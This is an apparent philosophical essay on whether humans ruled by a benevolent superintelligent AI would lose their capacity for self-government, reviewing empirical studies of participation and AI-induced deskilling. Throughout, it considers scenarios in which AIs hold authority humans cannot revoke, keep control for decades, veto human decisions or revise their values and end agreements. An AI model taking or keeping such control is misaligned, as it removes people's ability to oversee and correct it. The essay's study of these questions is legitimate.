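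The author thinks AIs are likely enough to hand control back that people shouldn't dismantle their decision-making institutions in the meantime. A commenter replied that keeping the institutions is necessary but probably not sufficient, because they can formally survive while the people in them lose the ability to take back control. The author expects humans to be busy after handing control to AIs, answering the AIs' questions and commenting on their proposals. The commenter objected that reviewing somebody else's plan doesn't exercise the ability to make a plan, decide under pressure and carry it through. AIs would also take over the most expensive decisions first, and those are the ones that build judgement. As long as the AIs did well, nobody would notice the loss, and spare human capacity would look like a waste of money.

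The reader offered an argument without measurements, though researchers have measured loss of skill in people who rely on automated systems. The claim that people can judge only the kind of work they have done is also too strong, since a diner who can't cook can still judge a meal. But the diner knows at once whether the meal is good, while the faults of a pension system may take thirty years to appear. Experience of doing the work probably matters a great deal when faults take that long to appear.

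Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how human ability could decline without anyone wishing it to. When firms and workers expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to invest in learning it, which makes the switch to AI more necessary. The paper concerns an economy of competing AI systems and warns of an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence. A benevolent AI ruler would avoid many of these dangers, but people would still have less reason to learn the work it does. A nineteen-year-old has little reason to spend ten years learning public finance if the AI may keep control of the treasury for forty years or permanently.

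Adelstein wants an early handoff to be reversible, but he denies that irreversibility counts only against AI rule, since humans have also locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. He sees no obvious reason why human power that may later pass to AI should be less risky than AI power that may later pass to humans. One possible reason is that humans may forget how to govern during fifty years of AI rule, while AIs would keep that ability during fifty years of human rule. Adelstein could reply that humans might destroy themselves in those fifty years, leaving nobody to hand over power. Which risk is greater depends on how dangerous those years would be under human rule.

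On Forethought's podcast, Daniel Kokotajlo and his interviewer Fin Moorhouse discussed tying humanity to the mast, which means giving AIs authority that humans can't take back. There is a reasonable case for this. Kokotajlo suggests that the United States and China might have AIs enforce an agreement because neither can trust the other's leaders to keep their word. The agreement would be worth little if either government could take its authority back whenever it liked. Ambitious people might also try to seize a right of reversal. These are reasons to make reversal slow and difficult, as constitutions often do, but they don't justify making it impossible.

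### Four ways to end tutelage

Before AI rule begins, people who want it to be temporary have to settle how it will end, while they can still set the terms.

With a fixed date, nobody has to judge when tutelage should end, and setting one led to independence for the Philippines after 18 years of argument about stability. But nobody can foresee conditions on that date. An AI that left as promised on 1 January 2060, in the middle of an epidemic, might cause millions of deaths. If it may postpone its departure in an emergency, the AI decides what counts as an emergency. The UN General Assembly wanted a speedy end to colonialism in 1960, but it voted 47 to 29 against a Soviet proposal to make every colony independent by the end of 1961.

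A test of readiness avoids an arbitrary date, but somebody has to set and mark it. The League's commission could judge Iraq's readiness from outside. No outside body of humans could easily check a superintelligence's verdict, and humans who marked their own test would hardly be impartial. The same problem arises when people try to judge an AI. According to Forethought, Adelstein and Moorhouse discussed whether people could tell that an AI was better than humans at philosophy, and Moorhouse doubted that having AIs evaluate themselves would work well enough.

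Real work would be a better test than any examination. The city could run its flood defences for ten years, be judged against a standard that people had set beforehand, and then take on something larger. The inhabitants would get practice as well as a chance to prove themselves. But the test is real only if they are allowed to fail, and people could drown if the flood defences failed.

In 1960 the UN General Assembly's answer was that tutelage should end when the ward demands it. This leaves people free to refuse independence, as the American representative said Puerto Ricans had done by choosing association with the United States. But under a benevolent AI, contented wards may never ask. People who have never seen a human government may not miss it, just as most city dwellers don't miss growing their own wheat, and an AI could influence what they want without meaning to. If they do vote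 to end the tutelage, 51 per cent could expose the other 49 per cent to dangers they had voted to avoid.

Raising human abilities, as good parents do for their children, deals with the incapacity directly. Education and practice could achieve some of this, and AI advice could add more. But if the demands of governing keep rising, or if the AI waits for people to catch up with it, ordinary learning won't be enough, and the AI might have to alter their minds. It would then also be choosing what sort of people replaced it. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* opposes letting superintelligent AIs modify human psychology, because that could easily go wrong. It expresses the hope that people will improve themselves by talking to each other and reading essays that humans wrote, and describes a hypothetical AI that reports how far its choice of essay could have manipulated the reader.

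These methods have different weaknesses, so people could combine them. The AI's authority might lapse every ten years unless they voted to renew it, while cities and regions took over more of its work between votes. People could then keep the AI through an epidemic, and even those content with its rule would have to consider whether to end it, which they might never have done otherwise. But the vote offers a real choice only if people could govern themselves without the AI. If nobody alive at the third renewal has ever run a ministry, they will probably vote to renew because they have no alternative.

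## Evidence on whether taking part in decisions develops people

People who have never governed may be unable to take power back from an AI, and if Mill was right, they will also be less capable in general. Mill's claim is causal, so researchers can look for evidence of it.

Suppose a plumber spends two years on the committee that runs her city's flood defences. Her experience would support Mill's argument if serving on the committee made her better at weighing evidence or at working with people she disagrees with, and if the improvement lasted for years afterwards. It would offer much less support if she only enjoyed the meetings.

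The hardest part is establishing that participation causes people to develop, because people usually choose whether to take part. Suppose 60 of 100 committee members can explain the city's budget, compared with 30 of 100 of their neighbours. If 55 of the members could already explain it when they joined, only five learned to do so while serving, and the comparison with neighbours greatly overstates the committee's effect. Social scientists call this problem self-selection, and it affects most of the older evidence that participation is good for people.

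### Pateman's claim and Mansbridge's doubts

The political theorist Carole Pateman revived Mill's argument in *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970), claiming that people learn to participate by participating. Theorists at the time treated apathy as useful to a democracy, as she recalled in *Participatory Democracy Revisited* (2012). She thought the workplace was especially important because adults spend so much of their lives there giving or taking orders. If she was right, workers with a say in decisions should gain what political scientists call efficacy, the belief that they can affect what happens in politics.

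Pateman also distinguished kinds of participation by how much power participants have. In pseudo-participation, a manager holds a discussion to persuade workers to accept a decision he has already made. In partial participation, workers can influence the decision, but the manager still makes it. In full participation, everyone has equal power over the decision. A benevolent AI ruler that consults people offers them partial participation at most.

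Much of Pateman's evidence came from surveys in which people with more say at work also felt more able to affect politics, but confident people may be more likely to get jobs that give them more say. Jane Mansbridge, another theorist sympathetic to participation, reviewed the claim in "On the Idea That Participation Makes Better Citizens" (1999). She believed it because it fitted her own experience, but admitted she couldn't prove it. She thought participation changes character too slowly and subtly for social scientists to measure the change easily. That may well be true, but the same argument could be used to defend any theory that lacks evidence.

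According to The Jury Expert, a magazine about trials, Pateman and Mansbridge both doubted that anyone could design a suitable test. Researchers have since designed several, though none tests everything Mill claimed.

### Jurors whose trials ended early

Mill named jury service as one of his schools of public spirit, and it also gives researchers a way around self-selection. Courts summon jurors, who have no control over whether their trial reaches the end. The parties may settle, or the judge may declare a mistrial, before the jury deliberates. Gastil, Deess and colleagues used these cancelled trials as a comparison group in *Jury Service and Electoral Participation* (2008). They collected the records of 13,237 jurors from eight American counties and parishes and matched 8,614 of them to official voting histories, which typically covered about five years before the trial and five years after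 it.

A study of jurors found an effect on later voting in one group, people who had voted in fewer than half of elections before they served on a criminal trial. The table compares their later turnout with that of similar jurors whose trials were cancelled, adjusting for each person's earlier voting rate.

| What the juror did | Difference in later turnout |
|---|---|
| Deliberated and reached a complete verdict | 4.3 percentage points higher |
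| Deliberated but deadlocked on at least one charge | 6.8 points higher |
| Served only as an alternate | 2.2 points higher, which could easily be chance |
| Saw the defendant plead guilty before deliberation | 1.9 points higher, which could easily be chance |

Turnout did not reliably change among jurors in civil trials or among people who already voted regularly. Harder cases seemed to have a larger effect. Each additional criminal charge was associated with turnout 1.3 percentage points higher, so turnout would be about 4 points higher after a trial with four charges than after a trial with one. Deadlocked juries deliberated for nine hours on average, compared with about three and a half for juries that reached a verdict.

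Alternates are relevant to Mill's argument because they sit through the same trial as the jurors but take no part in deciding it, much as people under a benevolent AI ruler can follow public affairs without deciding them. Mill would expect alternates to gain less than jurors. Their estimated gain is smaller, 2.2 points compared with 4.3, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish that the difference is real.

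The 4.3-point figure is shaky. It passed only a lenient statistical test, which gives a false alarm about one time in ten when there is no effect. But Gastil and colleagues had predicted that infrequent voters on criminal juries would change most, and two other results in the same direction make the finding more convincing. The same researchers found a similar increase of 4.4 points among infrequent voters in King County, Washington, though it also passed only the lenient test. An earlier pilot in another Washington county, *Civic Awakening in the Jury Room* (2002) by Gastil, Deess and Weiser, had found an increase of 7.7 points.

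The effect is still small. An infrequent voter who faced 20 elections after reaching a verdict would vote in about one more of them. Voting more often is also only an indirect sign of development. Someone may vote because she takes more responsibility for public affairs, which is one of the faculties Mill lists, and still judge the candidates as badly as before. Nine of the twelve jurors the researchers interviewed connected jury service with voting at some point, often describing both as responsibilities. So it is plausible that a greater sense of responsibility explains the extra voting, but nobody tested whether the jurors had become better at weighing evidence.

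Gastil and colleagues suspected that juries affect people partly because they have real authority, and thought the closest comparison might be the British Columbia Citizens' Assembly of 2004, in which randomly chosen citizens drafted a proposal for the whole province to vote on. Citizens' assemblies give their members months of practice at deliberation, so they should be a good place to look for Mill's effect. But usually only a small share of those invited agree to serve, and they are probably more interested in politics than those who decline. Comparing members with the general public therefore raises the same selection problem as the flood committee.

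A related experiment had a comparison group but gave participants no power to decide anything. In 2019, "America in One Room" brought more than 500 registered voters together for a long weekend to discuss five national issues. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), James Fishkin and colleagues reported that the participants differed from the comparison group in how they voted about a year later, and attributed the difference to greater political engagement. If people can gain from discussions that decide nothing, an AI ruler could organise them for everybody without giving up any power.

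### Workers whose supervisors kept quiet

Researchers can rule out self-selection more firmly by deciding at random who participates. Wu and Paluck (2020), in *Participatory practices at work change attitudes and behavior toward societal authority and justice*, did this with 65 groups of sewing workers (1,752 people, mostly women) at a textile factory in China. Each morning, the supervisor of each group already held a 20-minute meeting to lecture about production and set each worker's target. In about half of the groups, once a week for six weeks, a research assistant ran the meeting instead and asked the workers to discuss their difficulties and ideas. The supervisor stayed in the room but had instructions not to interrupt. Each worker then announced her own production goal. In the other groups, an assistant only watched the usual lecture.

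Four weeks after the last meeting, the workers rated their agreement with statements such as "Obedience and respect for authority are the most important virtues children should learn". On a six-point scale, those from the participatory meetings averaged 3.87 and the others 4.23. The participatory group was also less inclined to believe that people generally get what they deserve, and reported being more interested in politics and more involved in family decisions. These differences are surprisingly large for meetings that lasted two hours in total.

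Wu and Paluck repeated the experiment with 172 administrative staff in 32 departments of an American university. This time the supervisors led the discussions, after training in how to listen. Two weeks later, staff who had taken part were again somewhat less deferential, averaging 2.70 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.90. The effect was less certain because the sample was much smaller, but it makes the novelty of free discussion in an authoritarian country a less likely explanation for the Chinese result.

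The main weakness is that the experimenters relied on what people told them. In China, the assistants who had encouraged workers to speak frankly were also on the team that gave out the survey, so some workers may have kept the same opinions but become more willing to share them with these visitors. Wu and Paluck say that later studies should observe what people do. The experimenters also measured attitudes rather than faculties. A worker who defers less will judge better if her superiors are often wrong, but she could judge worse if she defers less to someone who is nearly always right.

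The experiment supports Pateman's idea that experience at work carries over into attitudes towards society, but it gives less support to the idea that people need power to develop. The workers spoke and chose their own targets, but they did not run the factory, and the supervisors kept their authority for the rest of the week. In Pateman's terms this was partial participation at best. A supporter of AI rule could fairly argue that an AI that listened well would benefit people in the same way.

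After being listened to, the Chinese workers thought better of their own managers, but they also saw more conflict between managers and workers in society and took more interest in politics. If being consulted regularly by an AI had the same effect, people might come to want a vote as well. Mill expected education under a despot to have the same result.

### Clubs and elections

Tocqueville thought that people learn to cooperate in voluntary associations, which later writers called schools of democracy. Members of choirs, unions and campaign groups are more active in politics than other people. Van der Meer and van Ingen, in *Schools of democracy* (2009), confirmed this with a survey of 28,439 people in 17 European countries, then looked for signs that the associations had caused the greater activity.

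If associations teach people to be citizens, members who attend and volunteer should be much more politically active than members who only pay their dues, who can hardly have learned much from the other members. But most of the difference between members and non-members appeared with membership alone. In leisure clubs such as choirs and sports clubs, people involved in just one way, usually as members, had odds of political activity (such as contacting a politician or working for a party) about 50 per cent higher than people who belonged to no such club. The odds were about 60 per cent higher for people involved in three ways, and more than twice as high only for those who did everything, including volunteering and giving money.

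Van der Meer and van Ingen also checked whether members' skills and interest in politics explained why they were more politically active than non-members. If associations make people more active by teaching these things, most of the difference should disappear when members are compared with non-members of equal skill and interest. In most cases it shrank by only 10 to 20 per cent. They concluded that associations are "pools of democracy", which bring together people who were already inclined to be active.

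Their survey questioned people only once, so it couldn't establish who had changed or why, as they acknowledge. It also measured skill only roughly, by how capable people thought they were. But Dutch surveys that followed the same people for several years had similar results. People who joined associations were already more engaged in politics than those who didn't, and joining hardly changed them.

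This counts against Tocqueville's view of associations more than it does against Mill's argument. Mill thought that people grow by taking responsibility for the interests of strangers, as jurors do when they decide whether someone goes to prison. Most clubs don't give their members that kind of responsibility, and a choir member's decisions are about things like which songs to sing.

In *Does Compulsory Voting Lead to More Informed and Engaged Citizens*, Loewen, Milner and Hicks (2008) tested whether people who have a reason to vote also learn more about politics. They studied 121 students during the 2007 Quebec election, according to Loewen's own note on the study, *Compulsory Voting and Voter Knowledge* (2008). According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Clueless Voter* (2009), the researchers promised about half of these new voters $25 for taking two tests on civic affairs, and promised the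 others the same amount only if they took the tests and also voted.

The students who had to vote knew no more than the rest and didn't discuss politics more often. The Wilson Quarterly reports slight evidence that they paid more attention to the news. With only about 60 students in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a modest gain in knowledge. A payment of $25 may also be a poor substitute for a law that applies to everybody, because parties might work harder to inform people when everyone is going to vote. However, PsyPost's *Forcing people to vote doesn't make them more engaged citizens, study finds* reports that the Belgian political scientist Dieter Stiers also found no gain in engagement from compulsory voting. *(Un)Informed Voting* (Miles and Mullinix, 2021) reports that comparisons within and between countries give mixed results on political knowledge.

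Mill could easily accept all this, since a single vote in a provincial election gives a student little practical reason to think hard. The result is a problem mainly for people who defend national elections by arguing that voting educates the voter. A benevolent AI ruler that abolished elections but kept juries might preserve nearly all of the development that researchers have detected.

### Brennan's case that politics makes people worse

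The worst result described so far is that participation has no effect. In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan argues that it usually does harm. He describes most citizens as either "hobbits", who know and care little about politics, or "hooligans", who follow it as fans follow a football team. Hooligans have strong opinions and some information, but they seek out evidence for their own side and despise the other. Only a few people come close to being "vulcans", who weigh evidence without loyalty to a side. Brennan expects participation to turn hobbits into hooligans rather than into vulcans, as Mill hoped.

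An experiment by the psychologist Dan Kahan and colleagues is consistent with this. They showed about 1,100 Americans a small table of figures and asked what it implied. They told some people that the figures came from a skin cream trial, and others that they came from cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers did well on the skin cream version, but on the gun version they did well mainly when the right answer suited their politics. Their skill at reasoning did not protect them from bias, and it may have helped them defend what they already believed.

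If Brennan is right, supporters of AI rule have a considerably stronger case. They could argue that taking public decisions away from people would protect their characters as well as their lives, because neighbours with no power over each other's taxes would have one less reason to hate each other.

But Brennan's argument also has a self-selection problem. Politics may have made very active partisans biased, or biased people may be more likely to enjoy politics and become active. Kahan's experiment does not settle this, because he randomly assigned the topic, not how politically active people had been. Critics of Mill who dismiss evidence about keen committee members for this reason can't consistently accept the same kind of evidence about partisans.

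Defenders of democracy also think that ordinary citizens are more competent than Brennan allows. Klein and Porter (2025), in *Rethinking Citizen Competence*, argue that recent research, mostly on Americans, significantly undercuts common worries about whether citizens are competent enough for democracy. Even if they are right, this doesn't show that taking part in politics made citizens competent, since people could have learned to judge well at school or at work.

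The best reply draws on Brennan's own explanation of bad reasoning, which is that voters can hold foolish beliefs without consequence because a single vote almost never changes the result. This implies that people should reason more carefully when their decisions do have an effect, and evidence from juries seems to support it. Gastil and colleagues cite a review of hundreds of studies of real and simulated trials, which concluded that juries are rarely incompetent. Jurors hear both sides under strict rules, have no political party to support, and must give reasons to people who can refuse to agree with them. Brennan may therefore be right about campaigns but wrong about committees, in which case the harm to people's development would depend largely on which kind of politics they gave up.

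### What happens to skills that AI takes over

The studies of participation test whether doing something new improves people. Research on AI at work examines the effects of no longer doing something, or never having to start, which is closer to the situation of people under a benevolent AI ruler.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published the best-known study of skilled people, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, in 2025. Doctors at four Polish centres had begun using AI that marks possible growths on the screen while they examine a patient's bowel. The researchers compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent.

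The result is worrying because these were experienced doctors and three months is not long. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and other things may have changed over those months, such as the doctors' workload or the mix of patients. The study is a good reason to look for loss of skill, though it can't establish how much of the fall the AI caused.

In a randomised experiment reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. Everybody then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for the others, and had not saved a significant amount of time.

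The programmers who had the assistant write the code for them generally did badly on the quiz, while those who asked it to explain things did much better. This would favor an AI that advises people and leaves the work to them. But this comparison is weaker evidence than the main result, because the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and the more curious ones may have learned more with any tool.

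The Polish doctors and the programmers are only loosely comparable to people under AI rule. The doctors resemble the first generation, who once knew how to govern and get out of practice, and the programmers resemble that generation's grandchildren, who never need to learn. But a doctor performs hundreds of examinations a year, and spotting a growth depends partly on trained attention, which may fade quickly. Most citizens make public decisions so seldom that they have much less skill to lose. Political judgement also involves deciding what is worth having, and people could still practise this under an AI ruler when they argue with their families about whether to move house.

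The evidence about lost skill probably applies best to the people who do most of the governing today. A finance minister, an epidemiologist or the engineer in charge of a sea wall uses technical skills daily, and would stop using them once an AI took over. If these people lost their skills, it would be much harder to hand power back, even if everyone else's judgement stayed the same.

### How large the effect would have to be

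Mill's premise is that the faculties grow *only* with use, so he needs more than evidence that participation does some people some good. None of these studies tests that stronger claim. To test it, researchers would have to compare people who govern themselves with people who never could but were otherwise alike in schooling, wealth and safety, and no such pair of peoples exists. Real autocracies are an imperfect substitute because they also censor newspapers and imprison critics, which a benevolent AI ruler would have no need to do.

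The evidence better supports a weaker version of Mill's premise, that people become somewhat more engaged when they have to work through a real decision with others. It is strongest for small groups and for people who had been least involved before, and weak or absent for voting and club membership. Researchers have mostly observed changes in turnout and attitudes. They report very little about judgement, planning and cooperation, the faculties that matter most to Mill.

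The experiences in these studies were also brief. A jury that reached a verdict deliberated for a few hours, and the factory workers had two hours of meetings. Mill was thinking of a lifetime in which a person serves on a jury one year and a school board the next. Forty years of this might have far larger effects than one trial if each experience builds on the last, or the effects might fade between experiences. Nobody has followed people long enough to find out.

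The effects measured so far are far too small to outweigh serious losses elsewhere. An extra 4 percentage points of turnout among former jurors could not justify fifty extra deaths a year in a city that runs its own hospitals. But when a city makes a worse decision about tram routes or school hours, people lose some time and money. A modest gain in their abilities could be worth that loss, particularly if the city gave these decisions to people who had never been asked to make them before.

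## Whether people could develop without governing themselves

Even if people grow by taking part in public decisions, they may grow just as much in other ways. A benevolent AI ruler leaves private life largely free. People under it could study beetles, write operas, raise children and open restaurants, probably with better health and more spare time. This is the strongest reply to Mill, because one can grant his premise that the faculties grow only with use and still deny that people need politics to use them.

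Most people already develop without governing themselves. One reader commenting on Adelstein's essay in Forethought's newsletter observed that the vast majority of humans have no real hold on political power, yet don't necessarily lack agency in their own lives. The reader thought people might live more freely than they do today even under a benevolent emperor. Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* defends the opposite view, distinguishing politics that forms citizens from politics that only adds up their preferences. But it concedes that few people today would say their institutions sharpen their ability to govern themselves.

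In the developmental argument for self-government, the example of politics that forms citizens is ancient Athens, where about 30,000 men had political rights, out of perhaps 300,000 residents. The Assembly met about forty times a year, and most of these men spent a year on the council that set its agenda. A modern citizen who only votes in national elections gets nothing like that training, so if she judges people and plans well, she must have learned to do so somewhere else.

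### What private life leaves out

People don't seem to need political self-government to develop judgement, planning and cooperation, which are most of Mill's list. A woman who runs a restaurant has to judge suppliers, plan for a slow winter and face her staff if she gets it wrong. Researchers who disagree about whether a result is real have to argue until they find an experiment that would settle it.

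Outside politics, people get much less practice in settling binding conflicts with strangers. A restaurant partner who falls out with the others can sell her share, and a singer who hates the choir's programme can join another choir. Citizens who disagree about a tram line can't part so easily, because one decision binds them all and those who lose the vote have to go on living beside those who won it.

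A few private bodies come close to this. Suppose forty flat owners must decide whether to replace the roof of their building for £400,000. Each would owe £10,000, a retired couple on the top floor can't pay, and nobody can leave without selling a home. A benevolent AI ruler could leave that dispute to the owners, and they would learn a good deal about governing from it. But they would be working within rules about majorities and debts that they had no part in making. They would never have to ask whether those rules were fair, write their own, and then live under them.

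Answering for the result is also different in public life, because the result may affect people who had no part in the decision. In 427 BC, after the city of Mytilene revolted against Athens, the Athenian Assembly voted to kill its men and enslave its women and children. By the next day many Athenians thought the decision monstrous. They met again, narrowly reversed it and sent a second ship, which arrived just in time to save most of the men. It is hard to think of a private activity in which people discover that they have together ordered something terrible and must undo it themselves. But the Athenians learned that lesson by nearly killing all the men of Mytilene, and a benevolent AI ruler would never have put the question to a vote.

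A supporter could add that people lose little by lacking abilities they no longer need. Few people today can shoe a horse, for example. But families and neighbours would still quarrel under an AI ruler, and people who had never settled a hard conflict might take even those quarrels to the AI.

### Taking part in order to grow

An AI that did everything better than people would also change some of the private activities that are supposed to replace politics. A reader of the Cosmos Institute's essay wrote that human mathematicians are probably obsolete if the whole point of mathematics is to prove theorems, but that this is less clear if the point is what people learn while trying to prove them.

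In *The market and the forum*, the social theorist Jon Elster (1986) criticised theories that the main point of politics is its good effects on those who take part. He agreed that political work can educate and satisfy people, but only if they do it for a serious purpose beyond their own education or satisfaction. He called such benefits "essentially by-products", meaning that people who make them the main purpose lose them, much as trying hard to fall asleep can keep someone awake.

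Elster thought the same was true of art, science, athletics and chess. A chess player who claims to play for elegance and not to win is in bad faith, because there is no elegant way of losing. His political example was the historian E. P. Thompson's reply when someone asked whether a rally in Trafalgar Square would have any effect. Thompson said this wasn't really the point. The rally showed that democracy was alive and gave people self-respect, he said, just as Chartism had been good for the Chartists although they never got their Charter. (The Chartists were British campaigners of the 1830s and 1840s who wanted the vote for all men.) Elster replied that the Chartists themselves would never have said this. They gained self-respect by fighting seriously, which they did because they thought they might win.

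Chess is still worth playing under AI rule, because a player who has no hope against a computer can still want to beat her neighbour. Friendship keeps its value too, since friends care about each other and not about a result an AI could deliver sooner. Research is harder to sustain, because a chemist who knows that the AI solved her problem last year is doing an exercise, and she may find it hard to work at it for ten years. Games, friendship and family therefore support the reply to Mill better than science does.

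Elster's argument also threatens Mill's case for letting citizens do public work that officials would do better. If the officials are only slightly better, the members of a hospital board can still believe they are there for the patients. If an AI would run the hospital far better, the members know they are there mainly for their own good, and on Elster's account that good should then disappear. He allowed that an observer can praise a political system for its by-products, as Tocqueville praised American democracy. The founders of a constitution may even have such by-products secretly in mind, but he thought they could not coherently give them in public as the reason for adopting it.

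This seems too strict. The reason for having an institution can differ from the aim of the people inside it. A school may make children play football for their health, and the children may know this, but they still want to win once the match starts. Governments have publicly defended juries as good for democracy. According to The Jury Expert, Japan rewrote its laws in 2004 to create a "quasi-jury" system, partly in the belief that juries promote a more democratic society. About a decade earlier, the US Supreme Court affirmed a constitutional right to serve on juries, citing Tocqueville's claim that they are essential to democracy. These justifications probably didn't make jurors in either country care less about whether the defendant was guilty.

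Elster seems right that people learn from taking part only if they believe the outcome matters and depends on them. A school football match would teach the players little if the teacher announced beforehand that it would end in a draw.

### Decisions that someone else can undo

Supporters of AI rule could offer people practice governments, in the form of elected councils with real budgets. The AI would correct decisions that went badly, so people would get the training Mill thought self-government provides without being seriously harmed by their mistakes.

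But a safer practice government gives people less reason to think. Suppose a council makes a good decision 80 per cent of the time when it deliberates carefully and 60 per cent of the time when it is careless. The table shows the share of decisions that end well after the AI has corrected some of the bad ones.

| Bad decisions that the AI corrects | Careless council | Careful council | What care adds |
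|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Half | 80% | 90% | 10 points |
| Nine in ten | 96% | 98% | 2 points |
| All | 100% | 100% | Nothing |

If the AI corrects everything, the council members' thinking has no practical effect, like that of Mill's subjects under a good despot. They might still think hard out of pride, as people do over crosswords, but they would know they were only playing at government.

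A student council works under similar conditions. Everyone knows the school set it up to teach students something. The members will probably treat the meetings as a show if the head teacher reverses any decision she dislikes, but they will probably argue seriously if they have £2,000 to spend and nobody will replace the money they waste. The educational purpose does no harm as long as some decisions stand. But a student council also prepares its members to vote a few years later, whereas a permanent practice government would prepare people for self-government they would never have.

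A jury's decision has real consequences for the defendant. The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg notes that a jury's explicit aim is to determine guilt or innocence, although many who promote jury service today stress its potential to change how citizens see themselves. Tocqueville had a similar emphasis in *Trial by Jury in the United States Considered as a Political Institution*, a part of *Democracy in America*, where he treated the jury as above all a political institution. In *Jury Ignorance and Political Ignorance*, Somin (2013) writes that Tocqueville called the jury the most efficient way of teaching people how to rule. Tocqueville also worried that jurors might know too little, since juries began when courts asked jurors only simple questions of fact. Elster can accept all of this, because Tocqueville was judging juries as an observer, while the jurors were thinking about the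 accused.

Juries also suggest that people can develop with less accountability than defenders of self-government sometimes claim. The Cosmos Institute holds that people become citizens by sharing responsibility for consequences with others whose lives are connected to theirs. But *The Functions of the Jury* points out that jurors answer to nobody. They are drawn from the public, give no reasons for their verdict and then return to private life. A higher court can also overturn a conviction. Yet jurors seem to take the work seriously, and some of those Gastil and colleagues studied seem to have voted more often because they served. People may therefore gain from making a decision that they never have to defend in public and that somebody may later overturn, provided their judgement has a good chance of counting.

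An AI could remove the chance to learn from jury service without abolishing juries. Suppose it has already correctly identified a robber from camera footage and DNA. If the jurors know this, they are guessing at an answer that is already available, and they can only agree with the AI or be wrong. It would also be hard to defend letting them convict an innocent man so that they could learn.

A council under an AI veto falls somewhere between the student council and the jury. Even if the AI blocks so few decisions that members still have reason to think carefully, they may start to ask what it will allow instead of what the city needs. They may also become reckless, like legislators who sometimes vote for a popular bill they expect a court to strike down, because they get the credit and the court prevents the damage.

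If the AI vetoes only decisions that would probably kill people, the council can still build a useless tram line and have to live with it, but if the AI vetoes every decision it could improve on, the council has nothing left to decide. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* adds that deferring to a superintelligent judge would undermine people's self-respect, which depends partly on seeing themselves as a source of valid claims. If Elster is right about the Chartists, that self-respect is a by-product as well, so the AI couldn't preserve it by holding ceremonial votes, but might by letting most of the council's decisions stand, including some bad ones.

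Some researchers have proposed giving every citizen a personal AI agent that predicts her views and votes on her behalf. The citizens' own preferences would still decide, so this would not be rule by a benevolent AI. But *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) objects that people can't develop civic virtue by delegating politics to an AI agent. Agents that extrapolate from a first survey also give people no chance to change their minds. So people could in principle keep self-government but lose most of the development that Mill valued in it.

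### A territory where human decisions stand

Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, proposes giving humans more than a practice government. They would have "unfettered control over the solar system" and a large share of resources, while AIs decided how to use the rest of the universe. He expects people to find this acceptable because most of them care mainly about what happens around Earth, and because distant resources will take a very long time to reach. He admits that humans might commit serious moral errors at home, but thinks good values everywhere else would be worth that risk.

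That admission strengthens the case that his proposal would develop people. Because the errors would stand, the inhabitants of the solar system would have as much reason to think about public questions as people do now.

If people really had unfettered control of the place where they lived, tutelage would end for everybody there. They would not need to run the galaxy as well, because a people governs itself if it decides its own affairs, and most affairs in other galaxies would not be human affairs. Iceland has about 400,000 people, no army and very little influence over what the United States or China does, but Icelanders still govern themselves.

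It is harder to say what happens when the affairs overlap. Suppose a company on Mars creates a billion digital workers and makes them miserable. If the AIs intervene, humans don't have unfettered control, but if they don't, they tolerate one of the things Adelstein most wants AI rule to prevent. He seems prepared to tolerate it, but AIs that keep revising their values might conclude a century later that the bargain was a mistake, and no human could stop them from ending it.

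The history of the Cherokee shows that a people can run its own territory and still be a ward. The Cherokee had a written constitution and their own courts by 1831, when Chief Justice John Marshall described such tribes as "domestic dependent nations". He recognised their claim to their land, but compared their relation to the United States to a ward's relation to a guardian. Within eight years American soldiers had forced most of the Cherokee to move west. A benevolent AI would not want anyone's land, so it should not be expected to act the same way, but it would still decide how far people's territory extends and how long it lasts.

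Whether limited self-rule ends tutelage depends on who can change which decisions belong to people and which to the AI. Suppose the AI deals with epidemics while people run the schools. If people can vote to take epidemics back, they have delegated a task to the AI. If only the AI can reassign tasks, people run their schools by its permission and are still under tutelage, though it is less noticeable. An agreement that neither side could change alone would be an improvement. Supporters of such an agreement can point out that an honest person keeps a promise even after deciding it was unwise, and that an AI could likewise keep its promise after revising its values.

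Adelstein also argues that if disenfranchising people is wrong, AIs that reason better about morality would know this and act on it. This is a fair challenge to anyone confident that self-government matters, because they should expect a wise AI to agree. The AI might then return all public decisions to humans, including the right to move the boundary. If it returned only some of them, it would still be deciding how much self-government was good for people, as a parent does for a teenager.

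### What a people owes to itself

A whole people may have something to lose from AI rule even if each of its members develops well. Kant wrote about the human species as a whole in "Idea for a Universal History", published in November 1784, shortly before his essay on enlightenment. Its third proposition claims that nature wanted human beings to produce out of themselves everything beyond the mechanical arrangement of their animal life, and to have only the happiness or perfection they gained by their own reason. He thought this explained why nature had equipped them so sparingly, with hands but not a bull's horns or a lion's claws. Nature seemed to him to care more about their rational self-esteem than about their comfort.

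No single life is long enough for this work, so Kant thought that each generation passes its progress on to the next. He found it strange that earlier generations labour on a building that only the last will live in. An AI could finish the work at once and even supply a just constitution, though Kant called achieving one the hardest problem for the human species. But people would not have achieved this themselves, so by the third proposition it would not be the perfection that nature intended for them.

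Supporters of AI rule can draw on the same essay. In the sixth proposition, Kant argues that human beings need a master because they abuse their freedom in dealing with others. He concludes that a perfect solution is impossible, because any master they find will be another human being who also needs a master. A benevolent AI would be the master he thought nobody could find, since by assumption it does not abuse its power.

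Supporters can also argue that the AI's government would be humanity's own achievement, because humans built the AI. This seems true of the generation that built it. Later generations would inherit the government, as people now inherit mathematics. But people can add to the mathematics they inherit, whereas those born under a permanent AI ruler could only offer suggestions about how it governs.

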